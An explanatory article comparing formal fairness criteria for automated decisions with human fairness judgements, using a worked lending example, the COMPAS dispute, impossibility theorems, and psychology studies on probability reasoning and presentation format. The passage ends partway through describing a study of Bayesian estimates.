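# Gaps between human fairness judgements and formal distributive fairness criteria in automated decisions

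## Formal fairness criteria and how they conflict

Lenders, courts and employers use algorithms to predict whether a person will repay a loan, commit another crime or succeed in a job. They then use these predictions to make decisions, such as who gets a loan. A formal fairness criterion is a mathematical condition on such decisions. It requires some quantity, such as the approval rate or the error rate, to be equal for different groups or nearly equal for similar people. Researchers have proposed dozens of these criteria, and educational testers developed closely related ones in the 1960s and 1970s.

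A fairness judgement here means what a person says, or shows through their choices, about whether a decision or distribution is fair. These judgements often conflict with the formal criteria. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that a system can meet every technical requirement its designers set and still look unjust to the people it affects, who then have little reason to trust it. Some of the gap comes from error, since the criteria are statements about probabilities and people are bad at reasoning about those. Some comes from disagreement about values, and some from facts that matter to people but that the formula leaves out.

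Most formal criteria concern distributive fairness, which is the fairness of who gets what. Procedural fairness is the fairness of how a decision is made, including what information was used, who made the decision, and whether the person affected can contest it. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021) traces the distinction to earlier research on justice in organisations, where procedural fairness means that people get a justification for a decision and a chance to voice their concerns. If a bank loses half of an applicant's file before refusing her, she has a procedural complaint even if the bank approves every group at the same rate.

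Fairness criteria also differ in what they compare. Individual criteria compare one person with another. The best-known comes from Dwork and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and requires that people who are similar with respect to the task receive similar treatment. To make this exact, they assume a distance between any two people and require that the treatment of the two differ by no more than that distance. The criterion therefore depends on a distance that somebody has to supply, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a suitable one is hard to find in practice. Group criteria avoid this problem by sorting people by a label such as race or sex and comparing rates between the groups, which requires only counting.

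### Four group criteria and one bank

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay, and in group B, 30 would. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome the algorithm predicts, here repayment, so the base rates are 60% and 30%. In both groups, the bank's algorithm approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

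| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, and would repay | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, and would not repay | 8 | 14 |
| All approvals | 56 | 38 |
| Share of approvals that are repaid | 86% | 63% |

Demographic parity holds when each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate. Writing P(x | y) for the probability of x among the people for whom y is true, the condition is

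P(approved | A) = P(approved | B).

Here the rates are 56% and 38%, so the criterion fails. A relaxed form, which requires the lower rate to be at least four fifths of the higher one, also fails because the ratio is about 68%. Some authors connect this relaxed form with the "80 percent rule" in American discrimination law.

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, looks only at the people who have the favourable outcome. Among them, each group must see the same rate of approval:

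P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B).

Equalised odds is equal opportunity plus the same condition on everyone else:

P(approved | would not repay, A) = P(approved | would not repay, B).

The bank passes both, at 80% and 20%.

Predictive parity turns the conditional probability round. It starts from the people the bank approved and looks at how they turned out:

P(repays | approved, A) = P(repays | approved, B).

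The bank fails this criterion, with 86% against 63%. The same algorithm, run on the same applicants, is therefore fair by two of the four criteria and unfair by the other two.

One can defend demographic parity on the ground that all groups have an equal claim to the good in question. It also needs no record of who would have repaid, which helps because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have done so. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) makes the general point that equalised odds depends on reliable knowledge of the true outcomes, which is not always available. Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to demographic parity from Dwork's group. The first is that a bank could choose carefully in group A and at random in group B and still meet the criterion, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. The second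 is that the criterion rules out the perfect algorithm, which approves exactly the 60 and the 30 who would repay.

Equalised odds permits a perfectly accurate predictor and draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the standard objection that when base rates differ, the most accurate predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so equalising them means predicting less accurately than possible for some group. The chapter adds that if the outcome, such as "repaid" or "rearrested", already reflects past injustice, equal treatment conditional on it does little good. Predictive parity is attractive because it makes an approval equally strong evidence of repayment whichever group the applicant comes from. But ordinary machine learning tends to produce something close to it without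 being constrained to, at least for scores, so imposing it may not change much.

The choice of criterion also affects a lender's profit. Hardt and colleagues applied the criteria to American credit scores and found that a single cut-off for everyone earned the lender more than equalised odds, which earned more than demographic parity.

All four criteria are limited to information about each applicant's group, decision and outcome, which in the bank's case comes to eight numbers. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious". Two banks with the same eight numbers get the same result on every criterion, even if one looked at income and the other at the applicant's surname.

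### Why they cannot all hold

The conflict between these criteria became a public matter in 2016, over a tool called COMPAS that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a high-risk label nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. In the terms above, ProPublica had shown a failure of equalised odds and Northpointe was pointing to predictive parity. (The vocabulary flips between the two settings. A "positive" in the COMPAS data is a prediction of crime, so a false positive harms the defendant. In lending, a false positive is a loan to somebody who will not repay it.)

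Neither side had its numbers wrong. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when base rates differ, an imperfect tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates. The argument is short enough to give in full. Take a group with base rate p. Let FNR, the false negative rate, be the share of repayers whom the bank refuses. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of non-repayers whom it approves, and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of approvals that prove right. As a fraction of the whole group, good approvals come to p × (1 − FNR) and bad approvals come to (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of bad approvals to good ones is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, simply from what PPV means. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and solving for FPR gives

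FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A this is 60/40 × 8/48 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B it is 30/70 × 14/24 × 0.8 = 0.20. Both match the 20% the example started from.

If PPV is the same in both groups but p differs, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same, because the first factor on the right differs and a difference in FPR or FNR must offset it. To raise group B's PPV to group A's 86%, the bank needs six good approvals for every bad one. If it keeps the 24 good approvals, it can make only 4 bad ones, and the approval rate for non-repayers in group B drops from 20% to about 6%. If it keeps that rate at 20%, it has 14 bad approvals and needs 84 good ones, which is impossible because group B has only 30 repayers.

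In the COMPAS data, which cover 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If PPV and FNR are equal across the groups, the identity implies that the false positive rate for Black defendants must be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who did reoffend, which raises the ratio further. A good part of the gap ProPublica found therefore follows arithmetically from predictive parity and those base rates. The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova shows that where a high-risk label brings a stricter penalty, unequal error rates mean that people who never reoffend can expect heavier penalties in one group than in the other.

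Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a different reason. A group's approval rate is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of repayers whom the bank approves. In the example, this gives 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 56 for group A and 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 for group B. If both error rates are equal across groups but p differs, the approval rates can be equal only if TPR equals FPR. The bank would then approve repayers and non-repayers at the same rate, so its algorithm would be useless for telling them apart.

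The remaining pair, demographic parity and predictive parity, can both hold if predictive parity applies only to approvals. The bank could approve 28 people in each group, 24 of whom repay, so that approval rates match and so do repayment rates among the approved. Of the 72 people refused in each group, however, 36 in group A would have repaid, against 6 in group B. Barocas and colleagues prove that the conflict is unavoidable under a stronger condition, which requires refusals as well as approvals to be equally reliable in both groups. The bank's scheme also treats repayers very unequally, approving 40% of them in group A and 80% in group B.

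*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. The theorem covers three conditions. Calibration within groups means that in each group, 70% of the people who get a score of, say, 0.7 have the outcome. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for people who do not have it. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

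The bank example illustrates why. Let x be the average score of repayers and y the average score of non-repayers, each the same in both groups because of balance. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6 in group A and 0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3 in group B. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means every repayer gets the top score and every non-repayer gets the bottom one.

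The two exceptions also apply to the bank's decisions. If both groups had 60 repayers, the same algorithm would approve 56 people in each, 86% of them would repay, and all four criteria would hold. With perfect prediction, equalised odds and predictive parity would hold, but demographic parity would still fail because the bank would approve 60 people in one group and 30 in the other. Yes-or-no decisions have a further exception that doesn't require perfect prediction. A very cautious bank might approve 80% of repayers in each group and no non-repayers. Everyone it approves then repays, so predictive parity and equalised odds both hold, even though the bank has turned away 18 people who would have repaid. Barocas and colleagues therefore state the conflict for classifiers that make at least one false positive. Few real lenders or courts are that cautious, so this exception matters more for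 stating the theorem correctly than for practice.

According to an approximate version of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, a bank can come close to satisfying all the fairness criteria only if its situation is close to one of the exceptions. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) show that for any score calibrated over the population as a whole, a suitably weighted sum of the violations equals a fixed total, which they call the unfairness budget. This total is the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome is distributed between the groups.

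Their version for yes-or-no decisions applies to the bank. Assigning each approved applicant the overall repayment rate among approvals (72 out of 94) and each refused applicant the rate among refusals (18 out of 106) gives a mean squared error of about 0.159. Group A supplies 67% of the repayers and 36% of the non-repayers, a difference of about 0.303. The budget is the product of the error and this difference, roughly 0.048. Since the error rates are equal across groups, the whole budget appears as unequal reliability, split almost evenly between approvals and refusals. A fairness correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only redistribute the budget among the violations, while one that lowers accuracy increases it and better prediction reduces it. On the COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin found that methods for reducing one kind of violation tended to increase another and to enlarge the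 total. Because the budget is a net sum, violations in opposite directions cancel, so a small budget does not guarantee that each violation is small. However, earlier work by Bell and colleagues, which Elzayn and Goldin cite, found that several criteria can often hold approximately at once if small violations are allowed.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that an algorithm can satisfy any finite checklist of group criteria and still violate another criterion if the two groups' data differ at all, even when their base rates are equal. But a violation here means any difference between the groups in the average of any function of the recorded features. Someone who thinks that only certain differences matter morally can therefore accept the theorem without concluding that every algorithm is unfair.

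The same caution applies to impossibility results generally. Hellman (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, reports Green and Hu's view that treating an incompatibility of statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The theorems show that when base rates are unequal and predictions are imperfect, a designer has to choose among fairness criteria. They don't show which to choose, which is one reason to ask what the people affected think.

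### Measuring the gap

To compare a criterion with people's judgements, researchers need some way of getting at the judgements, and there are three in common use.

The simplest way to measure perceived fairness is to describe a decision or a system and have people rate how fair it is on a scale. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) belongs to this line of work. Ratings are easy to collect, and a questionnaire can cover outcomes and procedures in separate questions. But a low rating is hard to interpret. Someone who gives the bank two out of seven may object to the 56 and the 38, may have misread the 80%, or may dislike the idea of an algorithm deciding about loans.

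In a forced choice, people see two options and say which is fairer. A researcher might compare the bank's algorithm with an alternative that also makes 94 loans but approves 47 people in each group. Since no option satisfies every criterion, the answer shows which violation a person would rather accept, which a rating does not show. The answer also depends heavily on which options the researcher offers and which figures appear next to them. For example, a person who sees only approval rates can hardly base the choice on error rates.

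The last method is to study decisions people actually make, in an experiment or on the job. Hellman describes a study by Albright (2019) of judges who received bail recommendations based on risk scores and could depart from them. The judges imposed cash bail against the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Because such decisions have real consequences, they are less likely than survey answers to be mere talk, but the reasons behind them are hard to identify. Judges may override a score because they think it is unfair, know something about the case that it leaves out, fear being blamed if a released defendant commits a crime, or are prejudiced.

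## How people misread the probabilities in fairness criteria

All four criteria in the bank example compare conditional probabilities, and psychologists have documented since the 1970s that people reason badly about these. The four mistakes that matter most for fairness are neglecting base rates, confusing a conditional probability with its reverse, comparing counts instead of rates, and reading too much into small samples. Any of these can make an algorithm look unfair by a criterion it meets, or fair by a criterion it fails. In principle, one can tell such a mistake from a real disagreement by correcting the figure and asking whether the person still objects.

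### Neglecting the base rate

The standard demonstration of how people misread probabilities is a question about breast cancer screening. Among forty-year-old women who are screened, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman with a positive result has about an 8% chance of having cancer, because out of 1,000 women the test picks out 8 of the 10 with cancer and about 95 of the 990 without it. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) recounts David Eddy's 1982 report that 95 out of 100 physicians put the figure between 70% and 80%. Statisticians can also neglect base rates, such as the 1% here, according to earlier work cited in *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017).

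Suppose a benefits agency runs a fraud detector with the mammogram's error rates. In each of two groups, it catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 9.6% of honest ones, so it satisfies equalised odds. But 1% of claims are fraudulent in the first group and 5% in the second. As a result, about 92% of flagged claims are honest in the first group and about 70% in the second, which is a large violation of predictive parity. An official who neglects base rates will miss this violation and wrongly assume that a flagged claim from either group is probably fraudulent.

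Base-rate neglect can also lead to a mistaken complaint. The bank in the running example approves 56% of group A and 38% of group B. Someone who forgets that the groups repay at different rates may think this gap proves that the algorithm's error rates are less favourable to group B. The error rates are the same for both groups, and the gap arises because 60% of group A repay, compared with 30% of group B. A defender of demographic parity would still object to the gap, but it isn't evidence of unequal error rates.

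Fairness judgements are usually about somebody else's decision. Anderson, Leventhal and colleagues (2019), in *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others*, tested whether people neglect base rates when they assess another person's decision. In the study, 98 psychology students assessed a fictitious physician diagnosing whether a woman was carrying one baby or twins. The students knew that 90% or 95% of pregnancies were single and that the physician's test was right 70% or 75% of the time. Given those figures, "one baby" was always the better diagnosis, even when the test indicated twins. The students also learned how the pregnancy turned out, which the physician could not have known.

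| Diagnosis | Turned out right | Turned out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the base rate | 67% | 54% |
| Against the base rate | 59% | 39% |

The percentages are the share of judgements in which students called the diagnosis reasonable, converted from the averages that Anderson and colleagues report. The students gave some weight to the base rate, but more to whether the diagnosis happened to be correct. They called a bad diagnosis that proved correct reasonable more often than a sound one that proved wrong. Even a lender with a defensible policy will refuse some people who would have repaid, and people who hear about one of them may well judge the policy by that case.

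### Taking a conditional probability for its reverse

The physicians may instead have mistaken the probability of a positive mammogram given cancer, which is 80%, for the probability of cancer given a positive mammogram. To see how often people make this mistake, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had 60 students at the University of Salzburg write down their working on fifteen problems of this type. The students gave 433 answers to problems presented as percentages in the usual layout. They reasoned correctly in 69 of these, gave the reversed probability unchanged in 67, and adjusted it slightly in another 32.

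In fairness the swap has a particular consequence, which is easiest to see with the bank's results laid out in full.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Group A, would default | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Group B, would repay | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Group B, would default | 14 | 56 | 70 |

The bank approved 20% of the people who would default in each group (8 of 40 in group A and 14 of 70 in group B). Among the people it approved, 14% default in group A (8 of 56) and 37% in group B (14 of 38). Both calculations use the same 8 and 14 defaulters but divide them by different totals. Equalised odds, which the bank meets, uses the first rate, and predictive parity, which it fails, uses the second. A reader who mistakes one rate for the other has therefore mistaken one criterion for the other, probably without noticing that there are two.

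This mistake can lead to bad advice. If 37% of approved applicants in group B default, someone might take this to mean that the bank approves 37% of group B's bad risks. They will then think the bank is too lenient with group B and should tighten its standards for that group, which would make the bank's currently equal error rates unequal. People can make the same mistake about the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica reported how often defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk. Readers can easily misremember this as "Black defendants with a high-risk label were nearly twice as likely not to reoffend", which is a claim about the label's reliability and is inconsistent with Northpointe's figures.

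Machine learning researchers call a table of this kind a confusion matrix, and they often use it to explain fairness criteria to the public. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) interviewed 7 lay people and surveyed 102 about what they found hard in it. Two of the main difficulties were the direction of reading, which is where the swap happens, and terms such as "false positives" and "true negatives". The researchers then tested redesigned versions on 483 people, with a tool that predicts reoffending as the example. Describing the terms in the language of the case ("labelled high risk but did not reoffend") significantly improved understanding, and the most useful layout was a flow chart that leads the reader from one number to the next.

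### Counts, rates and small samples

In 1997, Yamagishi asked people to rate how dangerous various causes of death were. They rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the first risk is about half as large. Anderson and colleagues illustrate the same error with two drugs. If one drug causes a fatal reaction in 98 of 3,500 people and another in 1 of 10, people give too little weight to the group sizes.

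People can mistake a difference in counts for a difference in rates. The bank refuses 12 applicants in group A who would have repaid and only 6 in group B, so it wrongs twice as many people in group A. But group A also has twice as many repayers (60 against 30), so each repayer in either group has the same 20% chance of refusal. The bank also approves 14 of the 70 future defaulters in group B and 8 of the 40 in group A, which can look like favouritism towards group B even though both rates are 20%. Someone who knows the rates are equal could still reasonably care about the number of people wronged, but that is a separate moral question. The risk of confusing counts with rates grows when groups differ in size, as majorities and minorities do by definition.

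People also tend to overlook how sample size affects percentages. In Tversky and Kahneman's hospital problem, from their 1974 article on judgement under uncertainty, a town has a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15. Over a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies are boys. When 95 students were asked which hospital records more such days, 53 said the numbers would be about the same, 21 chose the large hospital and 21 chose the small one. The correct answer is the small hospital, which would have about 55 such days on average, compared with about 25 at the large one, because percentages vary more when they are based on fewer births.

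Formal criteria require probabilities to be equal, but auditors and the public see rates from a limited number of cases. Suppose a bank approves every applicant who would repay with the same 80% probability, and someone checks a subgroup with five such applicants, say women over sixty in one town. There is a 26% chance that the bank has approved three or fewer of the five, a rate of 60% or less. Across ten such subgroups, the chance of finding at least one rate that low is about 95%. Someone who looks for the worst-treated group among many small ones will therefore nearly always find one that seems badly treated, even when the bank treats everybody alike.

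Software for checking fairness encourages users to look for groups with poor scores. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for human resources staff and job seekers that displays the three groups with the worst fairness scores and lets users look up combinations such as women aged 18 to 33. An early version showed a warning when a group was too small to support a conclusion. The five people in a pilot did not notice the warnings, so the team decided to hide the results for small groups.

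### Whether non-experts understand the criteria

The classic experiments on how people misread probabilities concern mammograms and maternity wards. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether people understand fairness criteria after an explanation. They described each criterion as a rule that a decision-maker had to follow, for instance when making job offers to men and women, and gave worked examples. They then asked nine questions about what the rule required or allowed. In one question from the first survey, there are 100 male and 200 female applicants, 10 men get offers, and participants must say how many women should get offers under the rule. The answer is 20, but the options include 10, which someone would choose if they equalised the number of offers. In another question, participants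 are asked whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. Under demographic parity it doesn't, for the reason Hardt and colleagues gave when they objected to that criterion.

In the first survey 147 Americans answered questions about demographic parity alone and got 6.2 out of 9 right on average. That sounds respectable, but seven of the nine questions had only two possible answers, so blind guessing would have earned about 4. The second survey had 349 participants, and each saw one of four rules:

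- demographic parity
- equal opportunity, in the form that equal shares of qualified men and women get no offer
- the matching condition for unqualified candidates, that equal shares of them get an offer
- equalised odds, which combines both conditions

This time the explanations included pictures of coloured figures that represented the applicants. The average score was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing would score about 0.4.

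People did best on demographic parity and worst on equal opportunity, where scores were 0.11 lower. Several participants wrote that they couldn't see why a company would turn down qualified candidates. The wording probably contributed to this, because it described equal shares of qualified people getting no offer. Describing equal shares getting an offer would state the same requirement without the negation or the focus on an event that seems strange. Participants with at least a bachelor's degree scored 0.14 higher than those who had not finished high school. Graduates made up 43% of the sample, compared with 29% of American adults in the census figures Saha and colleagues used, so the general public would probably score a little lower.

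The second questionnaire was not a very good measure. Answers to its nine questions were not very consistent with each other, particularly for the two single-condition rules, and Saha and colleagues dropped the questions that fitted worst, leaving between four and eight per rule. Half of the participants also admitted to relying at least partly on their own ideas of fairness, despite instructions to apply only the rule. They scored lower than the people who stuck to the rule. Saha and colleagues think these participants used their own ideas because they had not understood the rule, since they were also worse at explaining it and, if anything, disliked it less. Even so, a wrong answer in such a test can come from someone who is saying what the rule should be.

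The most quoted result is that the people who understood least objected least. In the first survey, participants who wrote that they disagreed with demographic parity had averaged 7.0 out of 9 on comprehension, while those who agreed had averaged 5.5. In the second, comprehension had a correlation of −0.11 with both liking the rule and agreeing with it, which is too weak to predict from a person's score whether they will object. Diligence may explain some of the clearer difference in the first survey, because participants who take care over the questions are also more likely to write out a reasoned objection. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a criterion may dislike its trade-off or, more worryingly, that people harmed by a biased system may fail to protest because they don't follow the explanation.

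In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 non-experts charts explaining how biased models decided cases such as loan applications. The better people understood a model, the more bias they perceived and the less they trusted it. Kaufman and colleagues also varied the charts, which Saha's group had not done, and found that clearer charts raised comprehension and perceived bias and lowered trust. They could also raise trust without changing the model, by redesigning a chart so that people noticed less bias. The studies measured how well people understood the effect of features such as income on a single decision, not how well they understood group fairness criteria. Still, the results make it hard to treat a lack of complaints as approval.

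Verheyden and colleagues ran the most recent test on the criteria themselves, with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Participants answered questions about four fairness measures (among them demographic parity and the ratio behind the 80 percent rule) and about the overall score that a dashboard computes from them. The median test result was 39.6% before participants used the dashboard and 43.2% after a session of about 17 minutes. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. These figures aren't comparable with those of Saha and colleagues, because most of the questions were open-ended and many concerned the dashboard's score.

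Although the participants understood little, 42 of the 70 correctly named the group that fared worst on an attribute of their choice. Comprehension scores did not predict who would succeed, and the only significant predictor Verheyden and colleagues found was time spent on the task. The dashboard makes low scores easy to see, so people could identify the worst-off group without knowing what the score measured. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Prior familiarity with fairness measures correlated with how well they felt they understood the tool (0.51), but only weakly with how well they actually understood it (0.20). Saha and colleagues had likewise found no link between confidence and comprehension in their second survey. Anyone consulting the public about fairness therefore cannot assume that the most confident participants have read the numbers correctly.

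### How much of the problem is the format

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage drew a different conclusion from the errors about mammograms. They argued that people can solve such problems well when the information comes as counts of cases instead of percentages. For most of human history, people learned about risks by meeting cases one after another and keeping a rough tally, and percentages came into common use only in the nineteenth century. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared testing people with percentages to entering Roman numerals into a pocket calculator and concluding from the wrong output that it can't multiply.

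Their argument has a mathematical part, which the bank can illustrate. To work out from percentages how many approved applicants in group B will repay, one needs Bayes' theorem:

P(repays | approved) = P(repays) × P(approved | repays) / [P(repays) × P(approved | repays) + P(defaults) × P(approved | defaults)]

Filling in the numbers gives (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24/0.38, or 63%. The same calculation can be done with counts. Out of 100 applicants, 30 would repay and the bank approves 24 of them. The other 70 would default and the bank approves 14 of them. So 24 of the 38 approved applicants repay, which is again 63%. The reader doesn't have to remember the base rate, because the counts already contain it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call such counts natural frequencies. They have to come from a single population that has not been rescaled. "80 out of every 100 repayers and 20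 out of every 100 defaulters" also uses counts, but each group has been rescaled to 100, which removes the base rate, so the reader must put it back.

The experiment with the Salzburg students confirmed this. They reasoned correctly in 16% of their answers when given percentages and in 46% when given natural frequencies. Shorter versions of the problems, with only the two figures needed, raised these shares to 28% and 50%. The improvement with natural frequencies appeared in all fifteen problems, and the students received no instruction in between. In a smaller study with 15 students, describing percentages as shares of a group instead of as one person's chances made no difference. This is a problem for the usual way of reporting fairness, as a list of percentages for each group. The benefit of natural frequencies extends to professionals. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) gave physicians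 diagnostic problems in this format, 46% reached the right answer.

A good part of the deficit therefore lies in the format, and anyone who reports that the public can't understand predictive parity should first say how they explained it. But natural frequencies suit some criteria better than others. They are ideal for predictive parity, which depends on the make-up of the approved applicants. Equalised odds requires comparing, for example, 8 of 40 with 14 of 70, and readers tend to compare the 8 with the 14 and forget the totals. Counts do show sample size, so a reader given "3 of 5" instead of "60%" can see that the figure rests on only five cases.

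Pictures may help people take account of the denominator. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to ignore it when shown arrays of small icons, one per person. In their own second experiment, on judging a physician's diagnosis, people responded more to the base rate with icon arrays than with percentages or numerical natural frequencies. But they also cite two studies that found no overall advantage of pictures over numerical natural frequencies. Participants in the second survey by Saha and colleagues did not score highly even with coloured figures.

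Format also affects what people find fair. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked 80 Americans to vote on whether an algorithm should be allowed to use particular facts about a person, such as age, loan amount or number of earlier convictions, and to rate how fair using each fact would be, from 0 to 100. They analysed the answers of 75 participants. Half saw the data on each fact as a short text with summaries for three subgroups, and half saw a scatterplot.

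Overall, people voted to include more facts when they read text, but the effect depended on the kind of fact. In the lending scenario, text roughly doubled the odds that people would include facts about the loan, such as its size, and cut the odds that they would include age by more than half. The format effect was measured in votes, but people's ratings were consistent with their votes, averaging 77 for facts they included and 25 for facts they rejected. So the way organisers of a public consultation present a fact about an applicant can change whether people accept it.

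Van Berkel and colleagues avoid calling either format misleading, because a scatterplot contains thousands of individual cases that the text leaves out, so the two groups did not have quite the same information. Some participants clearly struggled, and one who saw scatterplots split by outcome called them "incredibly difficult for me to decipher". People with the lowest scores on a short test of graph reading gave an average fairness rating of 65, compared with 55 for those with the highest scores, and ratings also fell as education rose. The exact sizes of these differences deserve little weight, since each version of the survey had only about 19 participants. Saha's group and Kaufman's group also found that people who understood less objected less.

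### Errors that survive a good format

Even with natural frequencies, the Salzburg students got half or more of the answers wrong, although they were university students who were paid and spent about an hour on each session. McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis of two decades of such experiments found that 24% of answers were correct with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. People also still swapped the conditionals. The students in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiment gave the reversed probability, or a slightly adjusted version of it, in 12% of their answers with natural frequencies in the standard layout, compared with 23% with percentages.

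Fairness problems are also harder than the ones in these experiments. A mammogram question involves one population and asks for one number. To check the bank against equalised odds and predictive parity, a reader must calculate three ratios for each of two groups, use the right denominator for each, and remember that two of the ratios are for equalised odds and one is for predictive parity. Results from single-population problems therefore probably overstate how well people would do with a fairness report in the same format.

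A reader who gets all of these ratios right still has to decide which of them a fair bank should equalise, and she can't work that out by arithmetic. She may also think it is wrong for the bank to hold a group's repayment record against any of its members, however accurate the record is, and she would still think so after seeing better charts.

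## Why people call accurate group statistics unfair

Some people accept that a group statistic is accurate but think it is morally wrong for a decision-maker to use it. For anyone who uses lay judgement as a guide, this moral objection may be a reason to change the fairness criterion, whereas an objection based on an error is a reason to explain the criterion better. Psychologists have studied moral objections mainly with statistics about sex and race, and have often found them mixed with errors.

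### A man and a woman who performed surgery

Imagine a man and a woman who work at the same hospital. One is a doctor and the other a nurse, and you learn that one of them has performed surgery. The probability that this person is the doctor follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false):

P(doctor | surgery) / P(nurse | surgery) = P(surgery | doctor) / P(surgery | nurse) × P(doctor) / P(nurse)

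The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence, and the second is the odds before the evidence came in. Suppose that doctors are four times as likely as nurses to perform surgery, since nurses do carry out minor procedures, and that the man initially had a 70% chance of being the doctor. If he performed the surgery, the odds that he is the doctor are 4 × 70/30, a probability of 90%. If the woman performed it, the odds that she is the doctor are 4 × 30/70, or 63%. Stronger evidence narrows this gap. With a likelihood ratio of 100, the figures are 99.6% and 97.7%, and if only doctors ever performed surgery, both would be 100%.

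The same reasoning explains why the bank's approved applicants repay less often in group B than in group A, even though in both groups the bank is four times as likely to approve an applicant who would repay as one who would default. If the bank charged approved applicants from group B more interest for this reason, it would be reasoning correctly about their risk, but many people would call it unfair.

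Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, tested how people react to such reasoning. In their first study, 199 people recruited online read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. When asked who was more likely to be a doctor, 93% said the two were equally likely and 7% chose the man. They then rated "person X", who had said the man was more likely, on being fair, just, accurate and intelligent, and the ratings averaged 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 7.

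Person X scored 2.11 for fairness and only 2.31 for accuracy. If participants had objected on purely moral grounds, the accuracy score would have been higher, because someone can call a statement accurate and still unfair. Some participants may have thought the statement was false because they believed nurses never perform surgery. Up to two in five people said so in a later study, and under that belief "equally likely" is the correct answer. But too few people hold it to account for the whole 93%.

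The condemnation also depended on the profession. In the second study, 604 people judged a man and a woman who had both carved up a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete. At least a third now agreed that the man was more likely to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker, and person X's ratings rose to just below the midpoint of the scale. The base rate can't explain this, since men make up about the same share of butchers as of doctors. Cao and colleagues suggest that medicine's status matters, or that norms of equality are stronger in medicine. In a supplementary study, people also objected when the profession was pilot. The weaker objection to the inference about butchers suggests that people don't reject every inference from a group to an individual.

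In the third study, 402 people were told that whoever was not the doctor was a nurse, and 91% still gave the equal answer. This time person X's answer was chosen at random, and the average rating was 2.49 for the Bayesian answer and 6.34 for the equal one. Participants could also share any part of $0.30 with person X. On average they gave $0.04 if X had given the Bayesian answer and $0.10 if X had given the equal one. Participants kept whatever they didn't give, so this is weak evidence of conviction. A supplementary study provides stronger evidence, because people spent their own money to punish the person who had made the Bayesian judgement.

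### What the same people estimate themselves

In the fourth study, Cao and colleagues asked 896 people to estimate the chance that the man in the hospital was the doctor and the chance that the woman was, and 81% favoured the man. Each participant then learned one fact about either the man or the woman and gave a new estimate. Of the participants, 294 were told that the person had performed surgery. Participants also estimated how often doctors and nurses do such things, so the researchers could calculate what each person's new estimate should have been under Bayes' rule.

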